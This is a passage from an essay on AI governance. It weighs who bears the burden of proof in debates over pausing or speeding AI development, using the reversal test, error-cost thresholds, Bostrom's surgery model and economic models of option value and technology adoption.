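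Adding more poison would be absurd. But leaving the water alone has the same result as taking the therapy without any poisoning, so anyone who would leave it alone has a strong reason to favour the therapy today. The judgement that people should not add more poison already includes any difficulty in adjusting to a cleverer population and any risks from it.

### Would the opposite change be bad too?

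The test also applies to the pace of AI development, which could be faster or slower. Some decentralists who oppose slowing it might welcome speeding it up, for example with subsidies that brought five years of progress in three. They would pass the test, because they think the present pace is too slow. Thierer, who worries about slower growth and competition from China, seems close to this position. A decentralist who opposes both changes has to explain why today's pace is about right.

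They might answer that they object to the means of slowing AI, whatever the best pace is. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, for example, Belrose doubts that a global pause would work and argues that the institutions needed to enforce a successful one would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny too much. Neither objection implies that today's pace is ideal. To find out what such a person thinks of the pace itself, one could ask about a slowdown that needs no enforcement, such as a two-year chip shortage. Someone who would regret the shortage thinks speed has value of its own.

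Planners face the converse question. Scher and colleagues can answer it easily, because they reject speeding up and openly want a halt. The question is harder for someone who would freeze AI at roughly its present abilities. If they would not also take away the systems people use now and return to the AI of 2020, they seem to think that today's AI happens to be exactly as capable as AI should be.

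Defenders of a freeze at today's level of AI can reasonably point out that hundreds of millions of people have used current systems without a catastrophe, that nobody has that experience with stronger ones, and that taking away tools people depend on would harm them. These points support moving carefully from each level to the next better than they support stopping at any particular level, because someone could have defended a freeze in 2023 in the same way, and could do so again in 2030 with whatever systems exist by then.

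Failing the reversal test doesn't show whether AI development should speed up or slow down. If someone can't explain why today's pace should be best, some other pace is probably better. A planner will conclude that the better pace is slower and a decentralist that it is faster, but both will need evidence that the test doesn't provide.

### Where the test fails

The test has little force when someone has already been adjusting the quantity towards its best value. A patient whose doctor has spent months adjusting her dose has good reason to resist both a higher dose and a lower one. The pace of AI results from competition, investors' expectations and the supply of chips, and nobody has similarly adjusted it for the world's benefit.

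A follower of Hayek might reply that investors' decisions combine a great deal of scattered knowledge, so the pace they produce deserves some trust. This argument is less convincing because AI companies don't bear the full consequences of what they do. They would pay for only a small part of the damage in a catastrophe, which encourages them to go too fast, but they also collect only part of the benefit when their systems help to cure a disease, which encourages them to go too slowly. These two errors are unlikely to cancel out.

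A more serious problem is that the test gives a less definite verdict on large changes. Bostrom and Ord admit this in a footnote, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain an optimum. If the best pace lies somewhere between half of today's and twice today's, a person can consistently reject both a complete halt and a tenfold acceleration. Rejecting both a treaty that would stop training for decades and a government crash programme is therefore no sign of bias. The test is more informative about small changes, such as Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Someone who thinks the delay harmful, and would have thought it equally harmful to start six weeks sooner, needs to explain why the original date was the best one.

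The pace of AI is also less like a single quantity than intelligence is. One country can slow down while its rival doesn't, or safety research can speed up while training slows. Someone may oppose a slowdown in the United States alone but want one that included China, and a question about "the pace" would not capture this difference. In a detailed examination of the reversal test, the philosopher Clarke (2016) argues more generally that it is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they overlooked one way of meeting the burden it imposes.

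The double reversal test has a different problem when applied to AI. Suppose a new kind of chip is about to double the pace of progress, and governments limit training to keep the pace where it was. Later, a material needed for the chip runs out. If the limits stay, AI will progress at half its original pace. Someone who would keep the limits seems to have a reason to slow AI today. But by then governments have already paid to set up the inspections, and running an existing system can be worthwhile even when building one would not be. Set-up costs are a large part of the dispute over a worldwide treaty, though they hardly matter for a cheap gene therapy.

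### Three baselines

In the story of the poisoned water, people preserve the status quo in two senses. They first take the therapy, which preserves the present level of intelligence, and later leave the water alone, which means accepting whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The AI dispute is similarly ambiguous, with at least three candidates for the status quo.

| Baseline | What counts as a change | Who has to justify it |
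|---|---|---|
| A world without superintelligence | Building superintelligence | Developers |
| The present rate of progress | A halt or slowdown, but also a sharp acceleration | Anyone who would alter the rate |
| Present laws | A new ban or licence | Advocates of regulation |

Planners tend to assume the first baseline, a world without superintelligence. Humanity has always lived in that world, which is some evidence that it can go on doing so. But that world also has dangers, including nuclear weapons, and everyone in it eventually dies. This is why Bostrom in 2026 compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Several companies are also trying to build superintelligence now, so that world will not continue unless someone intervenes, and preventing superintelligence would take an enormous effort.

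A steady rate of AI progress would in time produce systems very unlike today's, just as a car moving at a constant speed keeps changing its position. Someone who wants the rate to stay the same is therefore accepting a great change in the world, though many decentralists talk as if continuing at the present rate were a way of leaving things alone.

This baseline also places a burden of proof on developers, which decentralists may not expect. If AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could speed up sharply, and a company that allowed this would have to justify departing from the present rate. Amodei's proposed waiting period would make sense on this baseline as a way to prevent a sudden acceleration. Someone who appeals to the present rate only when a government wants to reduce it is defending speed rather than the present rate.

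Present laws are easier to identify because anyone can look them up. They mostly allow companies to train whatever they like, so on this baseline the burden falls on Sanders and Casar, who want to ban superintelligence. If Congress passed their bill next year, the presumption would favour the ban by Whately's rule, and Thierer would have to justify repealing it, even though no one had learned anything new about AI. Thierer seems unlikely to accept this, and Miotti seems unlikely to accept that ControlAI bears the burden now merely because no ban has passed.

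Old laws sometimes deserve deference because legislators considered the problem and courts refined the answer. But hardly any legislator had thought about superintelligence until recently, so the lack of a law against training it is poor evidence that training it should be legal.

### Do most technologies go ahead without a pause?

Belrose puts the burden of proof on advocates of a pause because governments don't pause most new technologies. Her premise is surely true if we simply count technologies.

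The count may not be relevant to AI. A reader commenting on Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that most technologies have practically no risk of catastrophe, so the comparison fails for anyone who thinks AI's risk is significant. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 new technologies could do grave harm, and that governments require prior approval for 15 of those 20 and for 10 of the other 980. Then 97.5% of all technologies go ahead without approval, but 75% of the dangerous ones need it. Someone who knew only the first figure would badly misjudge how governments treat a technology that might be dangerous. Drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors all need approval before use, and all could kill many people if they failed.

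Belrose could reply that approval is different from a pause. A drug company can keep inventing new drugs while it waits for a decision on one, and it knows roughly what evidence the regulator wants. This distinction is fair, and it counts against a general moratorium more than against Tegmark's licensing rule. It matters less for superintelligence, since nobody can yet make the safety case that Tegmark's rule requires.

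Scientists and governments have also paused research itself. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and in 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In both cases people feared that something might escape from a laboratory and spread, which is closer to the fear about AI than the fear of a faulty aircraft is. But both pauses were narrow and lasted only a few years before guidelines or a review process replaced them. They are decent precedents for a short pause on a specific kind of training run, but they give little support for a worldwide halt of several decades.

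Belrose's premise also depends on the usual practice being a good one. Letting most technologies go ahead has worked well so far, which is evidence about ordinary harms, from which people recover and learn. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because every surviving civilisation has a record with no extinctions in it, including any that survived only by luck.

### Whether any baseline is neutral

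None of these baselines is neutral enough to justify placing a heavy burden of proof on those who depart from it, because choosing a baseline already treats somebody's preferred course as the one that needs defending.

Present law has a legitimate role in the meantime, because companies need to know what they may do tomorrow. So Sanders and Casar have to win votes in Congress, while OpenAI can continue without one. But this is a presumption in Whately's sense, which settles only which side must make its case first. It gives no reason to require near-certainty, whether of catastrophe before Congress acts or of safety before a future Congress lifts a ban.

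## Unequal stakes: the costs of over-planning and under-planning

The planner's best argument for an uneven burden of proof is that one error, over-planning or under-planning, may be far worse than the other. This argument doesn't depend on choosing a baseline. Over-planning means imposing a restriction that was unnecessary or did more harm than good. Under-planning means leaving AI development undirected when a restriction would have prevented serious harm. How much evidence a restriction needs depends on which error would be worse, and by how much.

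### The error-cost rule

Suppose a government must either restrict the training of superintelligence or allow it. Let p be the probability that allowing it leads to a disaster that the restriction would prevent. C_under is the cost of allowing training if the danger is real, and C_over is the cost of restricting it if there was no danger. Allowing training then has an expected cost of p × C_under, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_over. Restriction is better when

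p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which is the same as

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If both mistakes would do equal harm, the government should restrict training only when disaster is more likely than not. If under-planning would do 100 times as much harm as over-planning, the government should restrict training when the probability of disaster is above 1/101, or about 1%.

This is a simple case of Kaplow's equation. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, where the two mistakes cause losses of 50 and 950, the threshold is 5%.

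If the risk is 0.01%, as Ball estimates, the rule favours restriction only if under-planning is at least about 10,000 times as bad as over-planning. If the risk is 90%, as Tegmark estimates, the rule favours restriction unless over-planning is more than nine times as bad as under-planning.

Strictly, the rule sets a standard of proof without assigning the burden of meeting it to anyone. But a low threshold puts most of that burden on the developer, because it takes a great deal of evidence to show that a new kind of system has less than a 1% chance of causing disaster, and far less evidence to make a 2% chance credible.

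### Page on toxic chemicals

In a 1978 paper on toxic chemicals, the environmental economist Talbot Page based his argument on the unequal harm done by two kinds of error. Adelman's *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* quotes the central passage. If regulators wrongly decide that a dangerous chemical is benign, the catastrophe outweighs the modest benefits of using it. If they wrongly decide that a benign chemical is dangerous, people lose only those modest benefits.

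Page thought that ordinary statistical methods guard against the wrong mistake. Scientists usually assume that a chemical is harmless until they get results that would be unlikely if it were. By convention, "unlikely" often means a probability below 5%, whatever the stakes. Adelman calls such thresholds arbitrary.

For example, suppose a chemical doubles the rate of a tumour from 1% of animals to 2%, and scientists test it on 100 animals. If they know the normal rate, they need at least four tumours to report a significant effect. About 86% of the time they will see fewer than four and miss a real danger.

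Adelman's remedy is equivalence testing, which reverses the starting assumption. Scientists assume that the chemical is harmful, for example that it doubles the tumour rate, and keep that assumption unless the data rule it out. But 100 animals are too few for this test as well. If the chemical did double the rate, the scientists would still see no tumours about 13% of the time, so even a result of no tumours would not rule out a doubling at the 5% level. The same study would therefore usually leave the chemical on the market under the old assumption and always keep it off under the new one.

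Adelman also quotes a fairness argument. Too little regulation leaves people injured or killed, while too much costs industry money, so it seems fairer for industry to bear the uncertainty. This is less clear for superintelligence, because patients waiting for treatments would suffer much of the harm from an unnecessary ban, and an extinction would kill AI company employees along with everyone else.

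Page's argument also depends on the benefits being modest. That is a reasonable assumption for a new solvent when existing ones work nearly as well. Decentralists reject it for superintelligence, and many add that a restriction could itself be catastrophic.

### When the restriction is the catastrophe

In 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on pausing AI. Belrose argued that a global pause might bring permanent tyranny, which would count as an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett developed the same worry about an indefinite pause. Quintin Pope argued that AI already tends to concentrate power and warned against making this worse. If they are right, C_over could be nearly as large as C_under.

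Belrose also feared a sudden jump in capability when a pause ended. Most proposals at the time limited training but let chips keep improving. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum can buy would double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the limits all at once, companies could quickly train models far stronger than any researchers had studied, leaving researchers little time to find and correct the models' faults. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from jumps like this.

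Governments could lift the limits gradually, but Belrose doubts they would. Countries outside the pause would be catching up, which would create pressure to end it quickly. The decision might also have become a partisan dispute by then, with little connection to the state of safety research.

A treaty that also restricts research into algorithms, as Scher and colleagues propose, would reduce the jump because less progress would accumulate during the halt. But governments would have to watch more people, including researchers who own no large computers, which worsens the worry about tyranny.

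David Manheim, another participant, replied that Belrose was attacking a straw man and that nobody was proposing to pause and then remove every limit. Manheim wanted lasting international rules on dangerous models, with any pause lasting only until those rules were ready. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that anything will follow it, and that the coalition behind it might be too small to achieve much.

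Manheim's reply answers the charge that planners want a sudden release, but Belrose is right that governments can't be sure how a pause they start will end. Manheim himself wrote that one could reasonably prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI over three years of ordinary progress to a 10% chance with a two-year pause followed by 18 hurried months. He thought that if a pause expired, governments would have little new evidence to justify extending it and might respond too slowly to the jump that followed.

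Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagreed. He thought that if superintelligence is only three years away, researchers have no realistic chance of learning to control it in time, so it hardly matters whether progress is smooth. A "two-year" pause would be worthwhile even if it gained only six months, because governments could use the time to arrange a halt of several decades. He would take almost any proposal that stopped progress towards smarter-than-human AI over the status quo. He believed that acting too late would destroy everything of value in the future, and doubted that acting too soon would do comparable harm.

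Belrose and Barnett would say that permanent tyranny is such a cost. Bensinger can still favour a halt, because someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain without one should accept a considerable risk of tyranny to prevent it. But he then needs evidence that extinction is nearly certain, and Manheim said he could not see how anyone could be that confident. Manheim added that even a 0.05% chance of doom would be reason to insist that outsiders check a developer's safety claims.

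### An example with both catastrophes

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and a restriction would cut that risk to 7%. Suppose also that catastrophe and permanent tyranny are each a loss of 100, and the delay the restriction causes is a loss of 1. The restriction prevents an expected loss of 3 (3% × 100). If enforcing it adds a 1% risk of tyranny, it causes an expected loss of 2, with 1 from the tyranny risk and 1 from the delay, so it is worth having. If enforcing it adds a 3% risk of tyranny, it causes an expected loss of 4, which is more than it prevents.

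The table varies these made-up figures.

| Risk without restriction | Effect on that risk | Expected loss prevented | Added risk of tyranny | Cost of tyranny and delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cut by 30% | 3 | 1% | 2 | +1 |
| 10% | Cut by 30% | 3 | 3% | 4 | −1 |
| 90% | Cut by 30% | 27 | 3% | 4 | +23 |
| 0.01% | Cut by 30% | 0.003 | 1% | 2 | About −2 |
| 10% | Raised by 10% | −1 | 1% | 2 | −3 |

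The 90% row explains why Bensinger can accept a dangerous restriction, and the last row describes a pause that backfires as Belrose predicts.

The 1% threshold is based on the assumption that the restriction always works and that its only downside is delay. If the restriction instead removes 30% of the risk and adds a 1% chance of tyranny, the risk of catastrophe has to exceed about 7% for the restriction to be worthwhile. If it adds a 3% chance, the risk has to exceed about 13%. A planner who relies on the 1% threshold therefore has to show that the restriction would be effective and safe.

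A decentralist also has to justify the 3%, which should measure only the risk of tyranny that the restriction adds. Unrestricted development might also produce a tyrant if only a handful of people controlled the first superintelligence. A treaty that prevented this without creating much new power of its own would reduce the risk of tyranny. People may also think tyranny is less bad than extinction, since a tyranny leaves survivors who might overthrow it. If tyranny counts as a loss of 50 instead of 100, a 3% risk of it is an expected loss of 1.5, and the restriction in the second row becomes worth having.

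### Bostrom's surgery

Planners often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) instead compares it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease might die during the operation, but they will die without it, and if it succeeds they will live many more years. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and superintelligence might be able to prevent most of these deaths. On this view, a halt does great harm even if nobody abuses the power to enforce it.

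His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might have the annual death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%.

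The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, for a total of 60, the greatest acceptable risk would fall to about 33%. It would rise to about 67% if those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now.

Comparing a launch now with no launch ever ignores the possibility of making AI safer first. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait. In his model, each year of delay lets safety research remove a fixed share of the remaining risk, while people go on dying of other causes. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these optimal delays, among others:

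| Risk removed each year | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays come when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if the risk falls very quickly, and waiting achieves little if research barely reduces it.

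In the case with a 50% initial risk of AI killing everyone, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. After 9.4 years the risk is about 19%, and another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die of other causes in that year, and each would lose an 81% chance of a very long life, which also comes to about two percentage points. Waiting longer would do people alive today more harm than good, so the best launch date for them in the model is at 9.4 years, even with the remaining 19% risk.

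The 2.5% annual death rate is too high for the near future. Bostrom uses it because, if constant, it gives an average of 40 years to live. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. At 0.8%, the same formula gives an optimal wait of about 20 years instead of nine. On his other assumptions, the best wait is probably somewhere between the two, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

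Some of the model's recommendations also reverse when its assumptions change. With a 50% risk and no safety progress, the best choice in the model is to launch at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch at once. Bostrom warns readers of the forum version not to fixate on the specific numbers.

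In his more elaborate models, the best policy is to move quickly until a system is nearly ready to launch, then pause before full deployment, usually for months or a few years, because researchers would probably learn much more about safety once they could study such a system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It takes account of Ball's point that a system has to be built before it can be tested. It also means approaching the most dangerous stage quickly and relying on companies or governments to stop there, when the pressure from competitors may be greatest.

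Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. If a pause came too early and nothing bad happened, people might refuse to pause later, when it mattered. If it exempted national security, AI work might move into the military, with less openness and perhaps a greater risk of a coup. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because people might find a reason to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived. He worries less about a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he notes that current leads are only a few months.

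### Who counts in the calculation

All of this counts only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom calls this a person-affecting perspective. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later, for future work. His 97% is therefore the risk at which launching stops raising the life expectancy of existing people. Replying to a critic on the forum, he said that calling it an acceptable level of risk for society would be misleading. He also says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

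In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom can deny recommending haste whenever someone challenges him, while a sentence like the one about surgery still encourages it. The complaint has some merit, because the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without repeating in that sentence that future people don't count. Bostrom answered similar criticism on the forum by saying that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, but that it might form part of a more plausible view and was worth examining separately.

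Häggström's more important objection is that the model counts how long and how well people live but leaves out most of what they want. He guesses that ordinary people would find it absurd to be offered a 1,000-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse. A commenter on the forum similarly argued that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives, but he thinks it roughly cancels out, because old people would delay AI for their grandchildren's sake and young people would hurry it for their grandparents' sake. This reasoning covers only relatives who are already alive.

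It is unclear how much people care about later generations. Another commenter pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad. A critic of the paper replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom noted that governments spend far more on current citizens and leave large debts to future ones. Both observations about governments fit an ordinary view that future people matter somewhat less than present ones, which is far from the paper's assumption that future people don't matter at all.

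Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks requiring everyone's agreement would be too much, but wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Consent matters more here than the surgery comparison suggests, because a heart patient risks only their own life and can refuse, while building superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who object.

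People would also have good reason to disagree about when to launch. Suppose again that the risk is 50% and research removes 10% of it each year. By Bostrom's formula, an 80-year-old with nine years left should want to launch at once, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom recognises such conflicts, and argues that giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor would favour an earlier launch. Häggström's majority would probably favour a later one. His rule would also let a majority impose the delay on people who would die during it, so it needs a defence.

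One forum critic challenged the life-expectancy calculation with a different offer, in which 97% of people die for certain and the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same as in a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years, yet almost anyone would find the offer monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the offer leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These distinctions are fair, but they rely on moral considerations that the calculation leaves out. The gamble is also worse in one respect, because nobody is left if it goes wrong, whereas the 3% who survive the offer could have descendants.

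Another commenter complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to live much longer. Bostrom calculates that cheap and effective anti-ageing medicine would justify longer delays, but he doesn't estimate how likely such medicine is to arrive without superintelligence. A 30-year-old with a fair chance of benefiting from it has less reason to gamble on superintelligence.

### Counting future generations

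Bostrom's model can show roughly how much concern for future people would lengthen the acceptable wait. One forum critic suggested assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. With a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, they could then wait about 19 years instead of nine.

At the other extreme, suppose that only humanity's survival matters. Ordinary deaths no longer count against waiting, since other people will be born. The only reason not to wait is that something else, such as nuclear war, might destroy humanity in the meantime. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, the best delay is about 38 years.

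| What counts | Best delay | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| The life expectancy of people alive today | 9 years | 19% |
| The same, but people give up 10% of it for later generations | 19 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival alone | 38 years | 1% |

A planner could reasonably use these figures against anyone who cites the 97%. Bostrom himself notes that, from the impersonal perspective, very long delays can in theory be best if they reduce the risk of extinction.

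But the figures assume that safety research would keep improving at the same rate for decades during a delay, which Belrose doubts, and that the delay itself would be harmless. Counting future generations also makes permanent tyranny much worse, since they would all have to live under it. In the earlier example, suppose that each catastrophe is a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, because of all the people who would live later, while the delay is still a loss of 1. The restriction now prevents an expected loss of 300, and the risk of tyranny it can add while still being worth having rises from 2% to slightly under 3%. The delay becomes almost irrelevant, but the restriction is still not worth having if enforcing it adds more risk than that.

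A permanent ban would also deprive future people of whatever good a safe superintelligence could have done for them. Anyone who expects that good to be enormous has to count its loss as another catastrophe, though a smaller one than extinction if people could still live well without it.

### Whether large stakes can shift the burden

The error-cost rule depends on the ratio of the two harms, not their absolute size. If extinction is 100 times as bad as the worst result of restriction, the threshold for restriction is about 1%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, however large they are. So naming an enormous harm lowers the standard of proof only if the other side can't credibly name one of similar size. In the AI dispute, planners can name extinction, and decentralists can name permanent tyranny or the loss of a cure for ageing.

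Letting the size of the harm decide who bears the burden of proof would also encourage both sides to exaggerate. A planner could count trillions of future people, and a decentralist could count trillions who would live under a tyrant, without either of them learning anything about AI. Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle applies here too. Each side should give evidence that the disaster it fears could happen and explain why its own policy would make that disaster less likely. How far to trust their estimates is a separate question.

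Even reliable estimates might not settle what anyone may do. Some philosophers accept what Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, calls the Stakes Principle. Roughly, this is the view that when enough is at stake, people ought to choose the option with the best expected result, because rights and personal freedoms become insignificant by comparison. Mogensen argues that there are strong grounds for rejecting it. If he is right, a planner can't justify bombing a data centre just by multiplying a small probability by a vast number of future lives, and a company can't justify risking everyone's life by pointing to the centuries that survivors would gain.

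The stakes do strongly support modest precautions, because it is hard to describe a comparable disaster that such precautions might cause. Suppose that the delay in the worked example, which counted as a loss of 1, lasted ten years. A 90-day wait like the one Amodei proposed would then count as a loss of about 0.025. If it removed only a hundredth of a 10% risk, it would prevent an expected loss of 0.1, four times as much. A decentralist would struggle to explain how a 90-day wait could plausibly lead to permanent tyranny, but could describe several ways that a worldwide halt lasting decades might. Planners who want the longer halt therefore need much stronger evidence, both that AI is dangerous and that their own proposal is safe.

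## Irreversibility and the value of waiting

A 90-day wait does little harm, partly because a government can reverse it. The error-cost rule leaves this out, because under it a government chooses only once between restricting AI and allowing it. A government that forbids a training run today can permit it next year, when it may know more, but it may not be able to undo the results of a run it has permitted. Waiting can therefore have option value, which is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

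The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the value of waiting in 1974, and Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Suppose a government is considering flooding a valley to make a reservoir. If it builds now and later learns that the valley was worth more than the reservoir, it can't get the valley back, but if it waits and learns that the valley was worth little, it can still build. A cost–benefit analysis that assumes the government must decide today leaves out this difference, and so is biased towards building. Gollier, Jullien and Treich note in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000) that the argument holds even for a society that is indifferent to risk, as long as it expects to learn more.

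### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to deploy a new AI system throughout the economy. Deployment is worth 10 if the system is safe, and causes a permanent loss of 60 if it is harmful. The chance of harm is 10%. Deploying now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3, so a government that had to choose between now and never should allow it.

Now suppose the government can wait for one period. Waiting reduces the benefit of a safe system from 10 to 6, but by the end of the period researchers will know whether the system is safe. The government then allows deployment if the system is safe, gaining 6, and forbids it otherwise, losing nothing. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.9 × 6, or 5.4, and the government should wait even though deploying now would also have a positive expected value.

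This result depends on researchers learning something during the delay. If only deployment can reveal the harm, the government will face the same 10% risk a period later, with less to gain. Deploying at that point would be worth 5.4 − 6, or −0.6, so the government would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0.

The result also depends on the harm being permanent. If the government could stop the harm at a loss of 5, deploying now would be worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. That is better than waiting, even if researchers learned the whole truth in the meantime.

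| Situation | Deploy now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm, and research reveals the truth | 3 | 5.4 |
| Permanent harm, and only deployment reveals it | 3 | 0 |
| Harm that the government can stop at a loss of 5, and research reveals the truth | 8.5 | 5.4 |

Research seldom gives a complete answer, so tests during the delay might catch only some harmful systems. If they never condemned a safe system, they would have to catch more than 60% of the harmful ones to make this wait worthwhile. If the loss from delay were 1 instead of 4, that threshold would fall to 15%. Modest progress in safety research is therefore enough to justify a short wait with small losses, but a long halt would require much more.

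### When the prospect of learning favours caution

People also argue against precaution on the grounds that if scientists will soon know more, expensive sacrifices now may be wasteful. Gollier, Jullien and Treich asked when the prospect of better information should make people more careful today. In their model, people consume something useful, such as fossil fuel, over two periods. It may do damage in the second period in proportion to how much has accumulated, and nobody knows at first how severe the damage will be. Their analysis compares two societies that face the same risk, one of which expects to learn more before the second period.

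Better information has two opposite effects on that society. The society will be able to adjust its later consumption more efficiently, and this wealth effect makes it richer on average and reduces the need for sacrifice today. But its later consumption will also vary more, because it will react strongly to good or bad news. This creates a precautionary effect, in which people consume less now if they are prudent, the economists' term for people who save more when their future is uncertain.

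Gollier and colleagues found that the precautionary effect is the larger one only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. If v(c) is the value people get from consuming an amount c, then risk aversion is A = −v″/v′, prudence is P = −v‴/v″, and the condition is

P > 2A

Economists most often use a form of v in which A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, where γ measures how much people dislike proportional risks. The condition then becomes γ < 1. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 is indifferent to a gamble with equal chances of doubling and halving everything they consume. So, leaving irreversibility aside, the prospect of learning makes a society more cautious today only if its members would want to take that gamble. Most people would probably refuse it, although the estimates of γ that the paper cites range from 0.1 to 100.

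Even this condition is enough only for a restricted family of preferences, or for risks that are small or have just two possible levels of damage. For other preferences and risks, better information can shift today's decision in either direction.

Irreversibility favours caution more reliably. Gollier and colleagues added the constraint that society can't remove the harmful substance faster than it decays. When γ was 0.5 in their simulations, good information reduced the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. When γ was 2, information raised early consumption without the constraint, but adding the constraint made the two effects conflict, and early consumption fell over one range of information and rose over another.

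Gollier and Treich (2012), in *Option Value and Precaution*, conclude that the case for keeping more flexibility under greater uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because effects such as these complicate it. Unsettled science that will later become clearer could favour either holding back or going ahead, which weakens the case of AI planners who treat it as a reason in itself to hold back. Planners have a stronger argument if they rely on the permanence of the harm and on evidence that researchers will learn something useful before the decision comes up again.

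### Two models of AI adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to AI. The economy in their model has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses, a disaster arrives at an unpredictable time, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

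In this model, society learns just by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes a disaster seem less likely, even if few sectors have adopted the technology. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and faster later.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. Half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is the disastrous kind falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it should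 take almost 60.

Acemoglu and Lensman reach the seemingly odd result that a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Rapid growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years of delay hardly matter by comparison. The result holds only when the damage is larger than what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

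The 40-year figure also depends on the old and new technologies being equally good at the start. If the new one improves 0.6 percentage points faster per year, it is only about 6% better after a decade, so waiting gives up very little. If it were twice as good from the start, about a quarter of sectors would adopt it at once under the formula, and the rest within about 23 years. Decentralists who expect enormous benefits from AI could accept the model and still reject a wait of several decades.

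*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. Its model has two periods. Suppose AI brings a gain of 10 or a loss of 60 in each. Someone who expected to learn nothing should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below about 14%. If society can abandon AI after finding that it is harmful, and both periods count equally, the limit rises to 25%, because a harmful system causes a loss in only one period while a safe one brings gains in both.

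If society can't abandon AI, the prospect of learning about harm can either lower or raise initial adoption in Gans's model. When the chance of harm is 10%, it lowers initial adoption from all possible uses to about three-quarters of them. When the chance is 16%, society would avoid AI altogether if it expected to learn nothing, but with learning it should start with a little under half of the uses and expand if no harm appears. Gans also considers lab learning, in which researchers can detect harm without anyone adopting the technology. His results for the first period are below. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on the present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

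| How people learn | Society can abandon AI | Society can't abandon AI |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and some pessimists adopt faster |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists don't change |

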